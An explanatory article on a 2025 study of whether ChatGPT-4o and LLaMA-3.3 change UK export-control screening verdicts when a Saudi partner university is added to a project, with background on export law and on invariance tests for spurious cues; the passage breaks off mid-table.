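# How named partners and institutions sway language models' compliance judgments

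## What is a compliance judgment, and which facts is it supposed to rest on?

A compliance judgment is a verdict on whether a rule applies to a described project, or whether the project satisfies the rule. Universities, hospitals and banks routinely make such judgments, usually by having a trained officer compare a form with a legal text. Researchers have begun to try using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this work. The model receives the rule and a record of the project, and returns a verdict with reasons.

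A compliance judgment is useful only if it depends on the facts that the rule makes relevant. In one 2025 test, two models changed their answer from "no" to "yes" after researchers added a Saudi university to a project's partner list without changing the technical description. The test was about export-control law, which involves two questions, and whether the change was a mistake depends on which one the models were supposed to answer.

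### The screening task

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA-3.3 as screeners for a university export-control office. They took 50 project descriptions from the public portal of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British state funder. Each description had five fields: title, abstract, project partners, organisation (the host university) and department. In the first prompt, they asked whether the project's owner "should apply for export control items or not", and why.

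Each answer was yes, no or maybe. On this first run, ChatGPT-4o gave no "maybe" answers, while LLaMA-3.3 gave one for 55% of the projects. When the researchers added the text of the UK control list to the prompt, LLaMA-3.3's share of "maybe" answers fell to 8%.

A compliance officer at the University of Liverpool provided the answers used to score the verdicts, labelling each project as subject to export control or not and marking seven cases as ambiguous. These labels are one officer's reading of a short public record, which may omit exact performance figures or details of who will receive which files.

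### Export control and the universities

Export control laws restrict the transfer abroad of weapons and of things that help to make or use them. In the UK, the Export Control Joint Unit, part of the business ministry, issues export licences. The government's overview, *UK strategic export controls*, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. "Technology" here includes data and technical assistance, so a researcher can export it through an email, a file download, a video conference or a telephone call.

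The controlled items are listed in the UK Strategic Export Control Lists. The December 2025 edition, the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), combines a military list, a dual-use list in numbered categories such as nuclear materials, special materials, electronics and computers, and shorter lists covering items such as firearms and radioactive sources. The government changes the lists about twice a year. It laid the next changes before Parliament on 3 November 2026, and they are due to take effect on 1 December. According to the official notice, reposted in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), the affected entries include semiconductor manufacturing equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. A model that answers from memory may therefore apply an out-of-date edition, regardless of who the partners are.

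Universities have to screen because the law applies to anyone who exports, and a breach is a crime. The University of Cambridge's *Export Control* page warns principal investigators, who lead research projects, that they are likely to be personally liable. The government's guidance for academics, *Export controls applying to academic research*, lists ten high-risk fields of applied research, including materials technology, telecommunications, and instrumentation and sensors.

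That guidance is the main source for the law in this section. Its page records one revision since first publication, which WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, dates to 2 August 2024. Part of its checklist looks older than that. It includes the question whether the recipient will use or send the information outside the EU, as if transfers to EU countries needed no permission. Yet the government has issued an open licence for dual-use exports to EU member states, which would be unnecessary if those exports needed no permission.

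### The list question and the licence question

A compliance officer has to answer two questions. The list question is whether an entry on a control list describes the item or technology. The licence question is whether transferring it to a particular recipient for a particular use needs official permission.

One invented example is a project called "Rapid seabed mapping for coral surveys". According to its abstract, the team will build a synthetic aperture sonar, which merges echoes from many positions into one sharp image of the sea floor. The sonar will work at depths of up to 1,000 metres and resolve 10 centimetres across its track. At the longest range where it still resolves detail finer than 15 centimetres along its track, it will cover 650 square metres of seabed per second. The team will share its design files with its two partners, a British survey company and a university abroad.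 The ocean engineering department of a British university will host the project.

The UK dual-use list has an entry for sonar of this kind. It covers side-scan and synthetic aperture sonar designed for seabed imaging that meets all of these conditions:

- a design depth of more than 500 metres;
- a coverage rate above 570 square metres per second, at the maximum range that still allows a resolution finer than 15 centimetres along the track;
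- a resolution finer than 15 centimetres across the track.

The invented sonar meets all three, so the answer to the list question is yes. At a coverage rate of 400 square metres per second, it would fall outside this entry, though an officer would still check the others. The partners don't affect the result in either case. The lists also cover technology associated with listed equipment, so the design files may be controlled before anyone has built the instrument.

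| Field of the record | Bearing on the list question | Bearing on the licence question |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A hint about the technology | A hint about the use |
| Abstract: depth, resolution, coverage | Decisive | Indirect, through the answer to the list question |
| Abstract: sharing of design files | Identifies the technology to check | Shows that a transfer will take place |
| Partners | None on whether the figures meet the entry | Recipient, destination, possible end use |
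| Host organisation | None | Shows where the transfer starts |
| Department | A weak hint about the technology | Almost none |

Whether the university needs a licence depends mainly on the partner field. If everyone who receives the files is in the UK, there is normally no export, although the law still covers a transfer within the country when the person making it knows that the recipient intends to use it for weapons of mass destruction. If the foreign partner is in the Netherlands, the university needs permission but may already have it through an open general licence, a standing permission that lets any registered exporter send certain items to certain destinations, under set conditions, without applying case by case. If no open licence covers the partner's country, the university has to apply for an individual licence and wait.

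Whether an item is controlled and how easily it can be sent to a given country are separate questions, as a reform of June 2026 shows. The UK government merged two open licences for dual-use items and extended them to South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories, but did not change the control lists (Squire Patton Boggs, *The UK's new consolidated dual-use open general export licence*, 2026). It became easier to send an item within the new licence's scope to Seoul, although the item's technical characteristics and its place on the list were the same as before.

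The government can also require a licence for an unlisted item under end-use controls, also called catch-all controls. The military control may apply if there is a risk that the item is meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A second control covers weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them, and includes technical assistance. Baker McKenzie's *UK Introduces Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026) describes a third, which the government added in May 2026. If the government informs an exporter that goods bound for a country free of sanctions risk ending up in a sanctioned one, the exporter needs a licence. Separately, the law restricts dealings with people, organisations and destinations named on sanctions lists. So even the slower sonar, at 400 square metres per second, could need a licence depending on who receives it.

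For this reason the government tells academics to look into their partners before they agree to any international collaboration. They must check sanctions lists, news reports and other public sources for activities of concern. The relevant facts are what the partner does, where the transfer goes and what the recipient wants it for. Nationality as such is not among them. *Export controls applying to academic research* is explicit that a recipient's nationality does not decide whether export controls apply, and that handing technology to a foreign national inside the UK, with no transfer abroad, is not an export. (Some foreign students need a separate government clearance for sensitive subjects, and there nationality does count.)

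American law has a similar division. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an exporter classifies the item and then checks the destination, the end use and the recipient, using registers such as the Entity List to check the recipient. A further rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reported that the rule's suspension was to end on 10 November 2026 and that an extension to January 2027 was expected but unconfirmed.

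### Exemptions, and a case where the partner sends the officer back to the abstract

Much university work is covered by one of two exemptions from the controls. The first is for information in the public domain, meaning information available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Most undergraduate teaching falls under it. A manuscript qualifies only once it is published, so a researcher needs a licence to send controlled work abroad for peer review before then.

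The second exemption covers basic scientific research, done solely to gain new knowledge and without a specific practical aim. As a rough guide, the government suggests technology readiness levels, which rate how close a technology is to use. Research at levels 1 to 3 is more likely to count as basic. The exemption covers only dual-use technology, and it does not apply where there are concerns about the end use, the end user or the destination. The University of Liverpool, whose officer labelled the projects in the screening experiment, says that collaborations with companies usually fall outside it. The sonar team is building an instrument for a practical purpose with a survey company, so it could hardly claim to be doing basic research. A narrower exemption allows the minimum information needed for a non-nuclear patent application.

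The partner field can therefore matter to an exemption as well as to the destination. It can also matter less directly, as a worked case in the government's *Export controls on academic research* (2021) shows. A British researcher plans a commercial project with the research division of an East Asian aerospace company to study the surface electrical properties of a material under low-energy microwave radiation. At first, nothing on the control lists seems to apply. The advice is to find out what the company does and, if it works in defence, to consider military applications. On a second reading, the project description turns out to describe radar stealth material indirectly, and the dual-use list controls certain materials of that kind.

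The company's name gave the officer a reason to reread the abstract, but the material was on the list regardless of the partner. A laboratory in Leeds proposing the same work would have used the same material, and an officer who knew enough physics could have recognised it without seeing the partner's name. The partner was directly relevant to the basic-research exemption, which did not apply because the partner was commercial.

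Alotaibi and colleagues put all of this into a single question in their first prompt. A model that answers "yes" to it may mean that the technology is on the list, that the recipient is a worry, or that someone ought to check. Their last prompt, written with expert input, splits the decision into five steps:

1. Does anything leave the UK? If not, controls do not apply.
2. Does anyone involved intend a military use or a use in weapons of mass destruction, as far as the university knows or suspects? If so, controls apply.
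3. Are any items subject to US controls? If so, the project needs further review.
4. Are any items on the UK list, or is the project working with a sanctioned entity? If neither, controls do not apply.
5. Does an exemption cover the work? If not, controls apply.

This is much closer to how an officer works, but the fourth step still combines a fact about the item with a fact about the partner. As a result, a basic-research project with a sanctioned partner passes from step four to step five, where the exemption can release it, even though the government's guidance withholds that exemption when there are concerns about the end user.

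### What a wrong verdict costs

A wrong "yes" sends a harmless project to review, which takes up the officer's time and delays the researchers. If the office agrees with the model, the researchers may apply for a licence they don't need. A partner with other offers may not wait. Doubtful cases have also become harder to clear. Exporters could ask the Export Control Joint Unit to classify an item for them, but the government's *Notices to exporters* include one of 12 October 2026 on a temporary pause of that service. If wrong "yes" verdicts are more common for projects with partners in certain countries, researchers who work with those countries will face more delays than others doing the same science. The government's stated aim is to prevent misuse without restricting academic collaboration.

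A wrong "no" can lead to an unlawful transfer, and once the researcher has emailed the design files, they can't be recalled. Penalties range from fines and the loss of licences to up to ten years in prison. The mistake is also less likely to be caught, because a university that uses the model as a first filter may have a person review only the projects it flags.

Both kinds of error were common in the Liverpool experiment. With the early prompts, about 41% of ChatGPT-4o's "yes" verdicts and 45% of LLaMA-3.3's were for projects that the officer had labelled as not controlled. The five-step prompt did better. The percentages published for it are consistent with a set of 43 clearly labelled projects, 16 of them controlled. If that reconstruction is right, ChatGPT-4o missed two controlled projects and wrongly flagged four others, while LLaMA-3.3 missed one and wrongly flagged six. These counts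 are so small that a difference of one or two projects determines which model looks safer.

A university might reasonably accept two more false alarms to avoid one unlawful transfer. It would have less reason to accept them if they arose because the model used a partner's country to decide whether a technology was on the control list, since the country doesn't affect whether the technology is listed.

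## What happened when researchers changed only the partner university?

Alotaibi and colleagues took a project at the University of Oxford that ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 had both judged to need no export-control application. Both models said an application was needed when the researchers added King Saud University, in Riyadh, to the list of partners, but not when they added the University of Amsterdam instead.

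Including the original version, these are six verdicts on one project, out of more than 1,400 the study collected. The other verdicts help interpret these six because they show how often the models were wrong anyway and how easily rewording changed their verdicts.

### The study around the partner test

The study appeared in the proceedings of FedCSIS 2025, a computer science conference in Kraków. Three of its authors are computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, and the fourth, Joanna MacSween, is the university's export control officer. The paper does not name the compliance officer who labelled the projects. If it was MacSween, she supplied the correct answers and also worked on the method that was scored against them.

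The study had five stages. In Stage 1 the models received the project and the question, with no legal text. Stage 2 added the UK control list. The researchers ran both stages with the original prompt and five rewordings, producing 1,200 verdicts across 50 projects and two models. In Stage 3 they compared the verdicts with the officer's labels and sorted the disagreements. In Stage 4 the models reconsidered their mistakes, and in Stage 5 they followed the five-step prompt based on the expert's feedback.

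Precision is the share of a model's "yes" verdicts that the officer agreed with. Recall is the share of the projects the officer judged to be controlled that the model flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The Stage 1 figures below are averages over the five reworded prompts, while Stage 5 had a single prompt.

| Model and stage | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
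| ChatGPT-4o, Stage 1 | 73.5% | 58.6% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3, Stage 1 | 70.2% | 54.9% | 86.7% | 67.1% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Stage 5 | 86.0% | 77.8% | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3, Stage 5 | 83.7% | 71.4% | 93.8% | 81.1% |

Both models over-flagged in Stage 1, as their high recall and low precision show. The percentages are consistent with 15 of the 43 scored projects counting as controlled. On that assumption, ChatGPT-4o flagged about 21 projects per prompt, including about nine of the 28 that the officer had cleared, and LLaMA-3.3 flagged about 24, including about eleven of the 28. Answering "no" every time would have missed every controlled project but still scored 65% on accuracy, not far below either model.

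(The Stage 5 percentages fit 16 controlled projects rather than 15. One label may have changed along the way, but the paper does not mention a change. It also does not explain how "maybe" answers counted towards the scores.)

Rewording the prompt changed ChatGPT-4o's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points, or three of the 43 projects, and LLaMA-3.3's by almost 12 points in Stage 1, or five projects. At least that many verdicts must have changed between the best and worst wordings, and possibly more, since a new error can cancel out a correction. F1 ranged from 60.6% to 70.6% for ChatGPT-4o and from 63.4% to 72.2% for LLaMA-3.3. Alotaibi and colleagues call the effect relatively minor, which is true for an average over many projects, but the wording alone can still change the verdict on a single project.

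Supplying the control list barely changed accuracy. ChatGPT-4o went from 73.5% to 73.0% and LLaMA-3.3 from 70.2% to 71.6%. (The paper's discussion instead reports gains of 0.1% and 0.6%.) The list had clearer effects on LLaMA-3.3's consistency and confidence. Its accuracy varied less between wordings, and its stated confidence in its wrong answers fell by about 9 points.

The Stage 5 prompt scored best by a wide margin. However, the researchers developed it using feedback on the models' answers to the same projects they scored it on, so some of the gain may not carry over to new projects. They don't report holding back a separate set of projects for a final check.

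### One university added to the list

For the partner test, the researchers used paired inputs, meaning versions of one case that differ only in the detail under test. They report these results:

| Partners listed | ChatGPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| BT, Intel, Open Networking Foundation, Ori Industries, Yale University | No | No |
| The same five, plus King Saud University (Saudi Arabia) | Yes | Yes |
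| The same five, plus the University of Amsterdam | No | No |

The paper masks the project's title and omits its abstract, but the partners suggest research on telecommunications networks. BT is Britain's former state telephone company, and the Open Networking Foundation promotes open software for running networks. The UK government tells academics to watch telecommunications, among other fields, so the project may have been a fairly borderline case before anyone edited it.

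The models' written reasons changed along with the verdict. With King Saud University on the list, the models cited American export rules, including the Export Administration Regulations and, for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. They also reclassified the technology as dual-use and expressed more concern about sensitive or military end use. With Amsterdam on the list, the reasons did not change.

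Some of these reasons fit the edit better than others. The concern about end use at least relates to the recipient, which is what the researchers changed. The reclassification is harder to defend, because the technology was the same in all three versions. The models cited American law, but they had already cleared the project with Intel and Yale on the list. However, US rules can also restrict where American technology goes next, so a new destination could make them more relevant. The paper paraphrases the reasons instead of quoting them, so it is unclear whether the models named King Saud University as the cause.

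Alotaibi and colleagues conclude that the models tend to infer higher risk from geopolitical affiliation and may give too much weight to a partner's nationality. They add that this raises concerns about fairness and legal validity.

### The project with the RAF and Rolls-Royce

In a second case from the study, ChatGPT-4o flagged a cybersecurity project for possible dual use. The project's British partners included the Royal Air Force and Rolls-Royce, which makes engines for military aircraft. When the researchers asked it to reconsider in Stage 4, ChatGPT-4o changed its verdict to "not controlled", on the grounds that the project involved no direct transfers or controlled components, and recommended an internal review instead. The revised answer matched the officer's view.

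The model gave up its "yes" on a project with defence partners. This may be a milder form of the same error, with a military name prompting the first verdict, but we can't tell because nobody tested the model on the project without the RAF and Rolls-Royce. Cybersecurity research often involves encryption, a standard example of a dual-use technology, so the abstract alone could have produced that verdict.

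In the published reflection prompt, the researchers remind the model that it had said export control applies, then tell it to identify any mistakes in its reasoning and revise the verdict. According to the method section, they did this only for incorrect verdicts, so a model that gave way whenever it was questioned would do well on the test. A university wouldn't know in advance which verdicts are wrong, so it would have to question the correct ones in the same way and see how many the model kept.

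ChatGPT-4o corrected four of its 11 errors, and its F1 rose from 64.5% to 78.8%. These scores suggest that the RAF case is not representative of the corrections, although the paper presents it that way. An F1 of 64.5% with 11 errors means the model had correctly flagged ten controlled projects, and 78.8% with seven errors means it had flagged thirteen. If none of its correct verdicts changed, three of the four corrections went from "no" to "yes", and the RAF project was the only one the model cleared on reflection.

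When asked to reconsider, LLaMA-3.3 corrected none of its 11 errors, and its F1 fell because it missed additional controlled projects. It must have flagged those projects correctly before, so it seems to have reconsidered some of its correct verdicts too, contrary to the description of the method.

### What one project can establish

A strength of the partner test is its Amsterdam version. Adding any university makes the partner list longer and the project more international, and either change might push a model towards "yes". Adding Amsterdam made both changes, and the verdicts stayed the same. Comparing the two added universities with each other is therefore more informative than comparing either of them with the original list.

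Still, the result covers one project, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Language models' output is usually partly random, so the same input can produce different verdicts. The paper also gives no sampling settings and no noise baseline, which is the share of verdicts that change when the input is repeated or trivially altered.

We don't know how often a harmless edit would change a model's verdict, but two invented rates show how much this affects the odds of getting the published pattern (two changes with King Saud, none with Amsterdam) by chance. If the Oxford project was a borderline case, so that any harmless edit would turn each model's "no" into a "yes" 40% of the time, the pattern would come up by chance about 6% of the time. If the rate was only 10%, the pattern would come up less than 1% of the time. Both calculations assume that the four verdicts on the edited versions were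 independent.

The researchers also don't report how many projects they tried. They mention "paired inputs" in general but print only one set. If they had tried ten borderline projects of this kind and printed the most striking, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one showed the pattern by accident. Nothing in the paper suggests that they did this, but they don't explain how they chose the project.

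The change in the reasons is weak evidence that the new partner caused the change in the verdict. If it did, we would expect a concern about military end use. But a model that answers "yes" has to justify that answer, and dual use and military end use are the obvious justifications whatever caused the "yes".

The altered versions have no correct answer to compare with. The officer labelled the projects as they stood in the public record, and the paper does not report what the officer would have said about the Oxford project with a Saudi partner. The researchers write that the project's content, scope and end use had not changed. That is true of the technical description by design, but a new partner may be a new recipient, which is relevant to whether the project needs a licence.

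The paper also describes the edit inconsistently. The method section gives replacing EU universities with non-EU ones as its example, but in the table the researchers add a university and remove none. Replacing a partner removes whatever the old one contributed, while adding one makes the list longer. The difference probably matters little for this project because of the Amsterdam version, but anyone who wants to repeat the test needs to know which procedure the researchers generally used.

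The table prints "(Saudi Arabia)" after King Saud University but no country after Amsterdam. If the models received the names in that form, the mention of a country could have affected their judgments. The researchers may have added it only for their readers, in which case it had no effect.

### "Non-EU" is the wrong description

In their discussion, Alotaibi and colleagues write that both models treated collaborators from "non-EU regions" as a higher regulatory risk. Their own table is hard to reconcile with this. Yale, BT and Oxford itself are all outside the EU, and Yale is also outside Europe. Both models had cleared the project with all three on the record, so having a partner outside the EU, or even outside Europe, was not enough to produce a "yes".

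The two added universities also differ in many other ways. One is in a Gulf monarchy and the other in a country that belongs to both NATO and the EU. They differ in region, local language, academic reputation in the West and probably how often they appear in the models' English training text, and only "King Saud" names a ruler. A model might have reacted to Saudi Arabia in particular, to the Middle East, to any country outside the Western alliances or to an institution that rarely appeared in its training text. Any of these reactions would have produced the verdicts the researchers obtained.

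These explanations would predict different verdicts for other partners. A reaction to non-allied countries should also appear with a famous university in Beijing, whereas a reaction to unfamiliar names should appear with an obscure college in Belgium and be weaker for Beijing. The paper reports no tests with such partners. It therefore shows only that adding King Saud University changed the verdict, and "nationality bias" is one interpretation of that result.

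The paper also does not state which prompt or stage produced the partner results, and it does not report the pair under the Stage 5 prompt, which gave the best scores. That five-step prompt has separate questions on transfers abroad, military intentions and sanctioned entities, so it might have reduced the effect of the name or given the models a more explicit place to use it. A university that adopted the prompt because of its scores would have no evidence of how models using it would judge a case with a Saudi partner.

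Finally, the researchers started with a project that both models had cleared and tested whether changing the partner would turn a "no" into a "yes". They did not report testing the reverse, by removing a partner from a flagged project or adding Amsterdam to see whether a reassuring name could turn a "yes" into a "no". A change from "yes" to "no" would be more dangerous for a university, since it could hide a controlled project from the officer.

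On one occasion, with one project, two models from different companies changed their verdicts in the same direction after researchers edited the partner field. Neither did so after a similar edit involving a Dutch university. This evidence is not enough to calculate a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the verdict changes, so it can't be used to estimate how many projects in an ordinary caseload would be affected.

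Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* reports a larger survey experiment with the same design, but with human judges. In it, 7,154 American scientists considered a funding proposal whose foreign partner was in either Germany or China. 48% supported the German version without conditions and 30% supported the otherwise identical Chinese one, a gap of 18 percentage points. The scientists were judging whether to fund a project, not whether a law applied to it, so this result can't replace the missing figure on language models.

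### No published replication

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the partner test on either the original two models or newer ones. Alotaibi and colleagues announced plans to test more projects and models and to extend the work to sanctions screening, but they do not seem to have published a follow-up. Both original models are now several generations old, and how current systems would respond to the same edit is unknown.

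Part of the study could be repeated with little effort. The grant records are public, and the unusual combination of partners would probably identify the Oxford project. Meta released LLaMA-3.3's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so others can still run that model. ChatGPT-4o is harder to reproduce because OpenAI hosts it and the paper does not specify which dated version the researchers used.

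The closest test of a 2026 model doesn't include partners. For *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a few example items and asked which entry on the American control list covered each. The model had a tool for looking up the regulations. It combined rules from different parts of the regulations, converted units correctly and identified an Nvidia accelerator board from a photograph. It also recognised a controlled chip-making machine from its maker and product name, even though the researcher had mistyped the product name.

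The name in that last answer was good evidence because it identified the item itself. The model also relied on hints in the questions. One answer cited the match between the figures in the description and the thresholds in a particular entry, a clue that a real manufacturer's datasheet would seldom give so neatly. IAPS therefore recommends testing with realistic documents that contain plenty of irrelevant material. It reports no accuracy rate. It also did not vary who would receive the items, so its results don't show whether Opus 4.8 would react to King Saud University.

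IAPS also sets a much stricter standard than the Liverpool models reached. It considers no classification errors acceptable, and argues that having people review a model's classifications saves no labour because checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. A university that uses a model only to sort its caseload can tolerate more errors than a licensing authority can, provided that they don't fall mainly on projects with certain partners.

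*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), by a bank employee, tested openly available models in sanctions screening, the area into which the Liverpool group hoped to move. The models had to decide which alerts about possible matches with sanctions lists were false alarms. They left much less work for senior reviewers than a fixed rule applying the same policy, but they let through about 2% of the listed people whom the rule had escalated. Because the task was to compare names, the result does not show whether a name distorts a judgment about something else. The study's method is its most useful lesson for the partner test. The models passed a safety test registered in advance only because of an error in the data, which the author found by running the simple rule on the same cases.

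## When is a partner's name a spurious cue, and when is it evidence?

A spurious cue is a detail that changes a model's verdict when it should not, given the question asked, the rule that governs it and the rest of the record. "King Saud University" can therefore be a spurious cue in one compliance judgment and good evidence in another, even if both concern the same project. Alotaibi and colleagues treated the models' change of verdict as bias without separating the list question from the licence question, so their claim needs checking against each.

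### Three tests for a detail

Start with the text of the rule. If it mentions the detail, the detail is evidence. The control-list entry for seabed sonar mentions depth, coverage and resolution but no partners. An open general licence does name its permitted destinations, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Open general export licences (OGELs)*. A model that has to decide whether such a licence covers a transfer must take the partner's country into account. (For the same reason, the designers of JudiFair, a fairness test for models in the role of judge, left out labels that the law makes relevant.)

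Even the host university can change the correct answer. The *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026) covers exports from Great Britain to EU member states, but exports from Northern Ireland to the EU need no licence. If a tester replaced Oxford with Belfast in a project with a Dutch partner, the correct answer could change from "covered by an open licence" to "no licence needed". A tester who assumed the host never matters would then mark a correct model as wrong.

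A detail that the rule doesn't mention can still be evidence if it carries information about a fact that the rule does mention and the record leaves open. Suppose that the abstract of the invented sonar project omitted the coverage rate, and that the survey company was known for building mine-hunting sonar for navies. The company's name would then be evidence, because it would make it somewhat more likely that the instrument exceeds the threshold of 570 square metres per second. Once the abstract gives a rate of 400, the name adds no information about whether the instrument exceeds the threshold and becomes a spurious cue.

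Some list entries depend on what an item was designed for as well as how it performs. When an abstract is vague about that purpose, a partner's name can be evidence about whether such an entry applies. Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new open general export licence for dual-use items* (2026) mentions several of these entries, including protective masks "designed or modified for defence against biological agents". If an abstract described only "an improved respirator", an army's biological defence laboratory among the partners would be evidence about what the team designed it for. The partner's country would be much weaker evidence than its line of work.

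If a detail is informative but the rule doesn't mention it, the last test is whether the screener may lawfully and fairly use it. Suppose that projects with partners in one country involve listed technology more often than others. A model could use the country to guess a missing performance figure, and its guesses might be right slightly more often. But this would disadvantage every researcher with a partner in that country because of a pattern in other people's projects. That is hardest to justify when the missing fact is easy to obtain, and here the officer could email the engineer. Equality law may set further limits where a detail suggests a person's nationality or ethnic origin, as a surname can.

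### Invariance and independence

Researchers in machine learning have two formal ways of expressing the idea that a detail should not matter. One describes the model. If x is the record, f(x) the model's verdict and swap(x) the same record with a different partner, the model is invariant to the edit when

f(x) = f(swap(x)).

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) gave a general version in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. A model f is counterfactually invariant to a detail if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the detail. X(z) is the input we would have seen if the detail had been z and everything the detail doesn't affect had stayed fixed. This differs slightly from editing one field, because a real Saudi partner might also have changed the abstract, for example by adding a test site in the Red Sea.

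The other formal version describes the correct answers. Let Y be the correct answer to the question, D the detail and R the remaining facts. The detail is irrelevant when Y is independent of D given R, written Y ⟂ D | R, which means that

P(Y | R, D) = P(Y | R).

In plain words, someone who already knows the remaining facts learns nothing more about the correct answer from the detail.

A model's verdict can stay the same when the partner's name changes and still be wrong. A model that answers "yes" to every project is perfectly invariant in this sense, but useless. A model that ignores destinations is also invariant, and it will get the licence question wrong whenever the destination decides the answer. If the other facts determine the correct answer regardless of the partner, a flip between two partners means that at least one of the verdicts is wrong. If the correct answer also depends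 on the partner, the flip may be correct.

Someone therefore has to settle the independence question before a swap can count as a test for errors, and more runs of the model won't do that. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide which dependencies are spurious in a given application. Feder, Keith and colleagues agree in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), where an invariance test changes something an analyst believes to be causally irrelevant. They pair it with a sensitivity test, which makes the smallest change that ought to reverse the answer. Lowering the sonar's coverage rate from 650 to 400 would be such a change. The sensitivity test catches a model that always answers "yes", which would pass every invariance test.

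A university can't avoid the legal analysis by comparing how often the model flags projects with partners in different countries. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows why by comparing invariance with another property, whether a feature predicts the correct answer on its own.

Eisenstein uses a toy language in which every sentence praises or criticises a food. Praise of pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability (1+α)/4, while criticism of pizza and praise of sushi each have probability (1−α)/4. If α is 0.5, 75% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so the word "pizza" predicts praise. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence doesn't turn praise into criticism. Conversely, if "is" and "isn't" are equally common in positive and negative sentences, "isn't" predicts nothing by itself, but replacing "is" with "isn't" in "the pizza is delicious" reverses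 the meaning.

A partner's country could predict the right compliance answer without affecting it, and the reverse could also happen. Suppose that 40 of 100 projects with Saudi partners involve listed technology, against 20 of 100 with Dutch partners. A model that perfectly identified listed technology would flag the Saudi projects twice as often, even if it never used the partner field. Now suppose the question is whether a project needs an individual licence, and that no open licence covers Saudi Arabia. If 20 of the 100 Saudi projects involve a listed item, and 20 of the 100 Dutch projects involve a listed item that the open licence for the Netherlands excludes, then 20% of each group need an individual licence. The country alone doesn't help predict which projects need one, but for any listed item that the Dutch open licence covers, sending it to Riyadh instead of Amsterdam changes the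 answer.

Comparing flag rates across partners isn't enough to prove whether a model uses a spurious cue. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge, which in export control means knowledge of the law and the technology.

Veitch and colleagues found a similar difficulty with statistical definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal flag rates in every group, while equalized odds requires equal flag rates across groups among cases with the same correct answer. The definition an invariant model should satisfy depends on how the data came about, for example on whether the text determines the label or the label shapes the text. The two are generally incompatible, and a model can satisfy the appropriate one without being invariant. Veitch and colleagues leave open the ethical question of which standard to adopt, so we can't use these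 statistics to decide whether using a partner's country is fair.

A detail can also matter without being enough to decide the case. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish irrelevant features from necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive. The word "not" is necessary, because removing it can change the answer, although it doesn't determine the answer alone. They use two probabilities to make the distinction:

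- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it, and has a different label, would produce the label in question.

A partner's country is seldom necessary or sufficient for an item to be listed. It can be necessary for a licence requirement when the item is listed, but it is seldom sufficient. For example, adding a Saudi partner to a study of medieval poetry doesn't create a need for a licence.

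Joshi and colleagues point out that when a feature is necessary, swapping it should flip the model's judgment, so a flip alone can't show that the model made an error. The error to test for is treating the feature as sufficient. A tester can check for this by keeping King Saud University in the record and varying the technology. If the model flagged the poetry as readily as the sonar, it would be relying on the country alone.

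Such comparisons have their own weakness, because changing the technology also changes many other words. Joshi and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large, an older language model, two sets of sentence pairs with heavily overlapping words, to test whether it treated the overlap as a sign that the second sentence followed from the first. When the second sentence did not follow, the model was right 56% of the time in one set and 94% in the other. The harder set also contained grammar that was rare in the model's training data.

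(Joshi and colleagues use "spurious" more broadly than is usual in compliance. They call any feature spurious to the extent that it isn't sufficient, so in their sense a destination is spurious even where the law makes it decisive.)

### Was the King Saud verdict biased?

The argument that the models were biased can be set out like this:

1. The technical content was the same in all three versions of the Oxford project.
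2. Only the technical content bears on the correct answer.
3. So all three versions have the same correct answer.
4. Both models answered "yes" to the version with King Saud University and "no" to the other two.
5. So each model gave at least one wrong answer, and the partner's name was the cause.

The first premise is true by design. The fourth is documented, but with one project and no reported repeats, chance, rather than the name, could have produced the difference. The argument depends mainly on the second premise.

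For the list question, the second premise is close to true. A partner could matter for an entry based on design purpose, but a partnership with a general university in Riyadh is weak evidence of what an Oxford team designed its technology to do. The models' list verdicts should therefore have been the same for all three versions.

The argument doesn't establish which verdict was wrong, though. If the technology was on the list, the models were right about the King Saud version and wrong about the other two. In the government's worked case about radar-absorbing material, a partner's name prompted the officer to reread the abstract, which did describe a listed item. Something similar could have happened here, and the paper doesn't give the officer's label for the original project, which would help to rule it out. Even then, the models would have been at fault for recognising a listed technology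 only when the named partner seemed suspicious.

For the licence question, the second premise is false, because UK law treats Dutch and Saudi destinations differently for most listed dual-use items. The merged open licence of June 2026 covers most such items for all EU states and the United States, but its list of destinations did not include Saudi Arabia. Alotaibi and colleagues ran their test before the merger, but Baker McKenzie reports that the two older licences already covered the EU and the United States. An open licence could therefore cover exports to Yale, one of the Oxford project's original partners, and to Amsterdam, whereas exports to King Saud University might require an individual application.

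The table below shows the correct answers under different assumptions. In every case, the files go to all partners, no exemption applies and no partner is under sanctions.

| Question, and facts assumed | Original partners, including Yale | King Saud University added | Amsterdam added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the technology on the list? It isn't | No | No | No |
| Is the technology on the list? It is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
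| Is an individual licence needed? Unlisted technology, no concern about end use | No | No | No |
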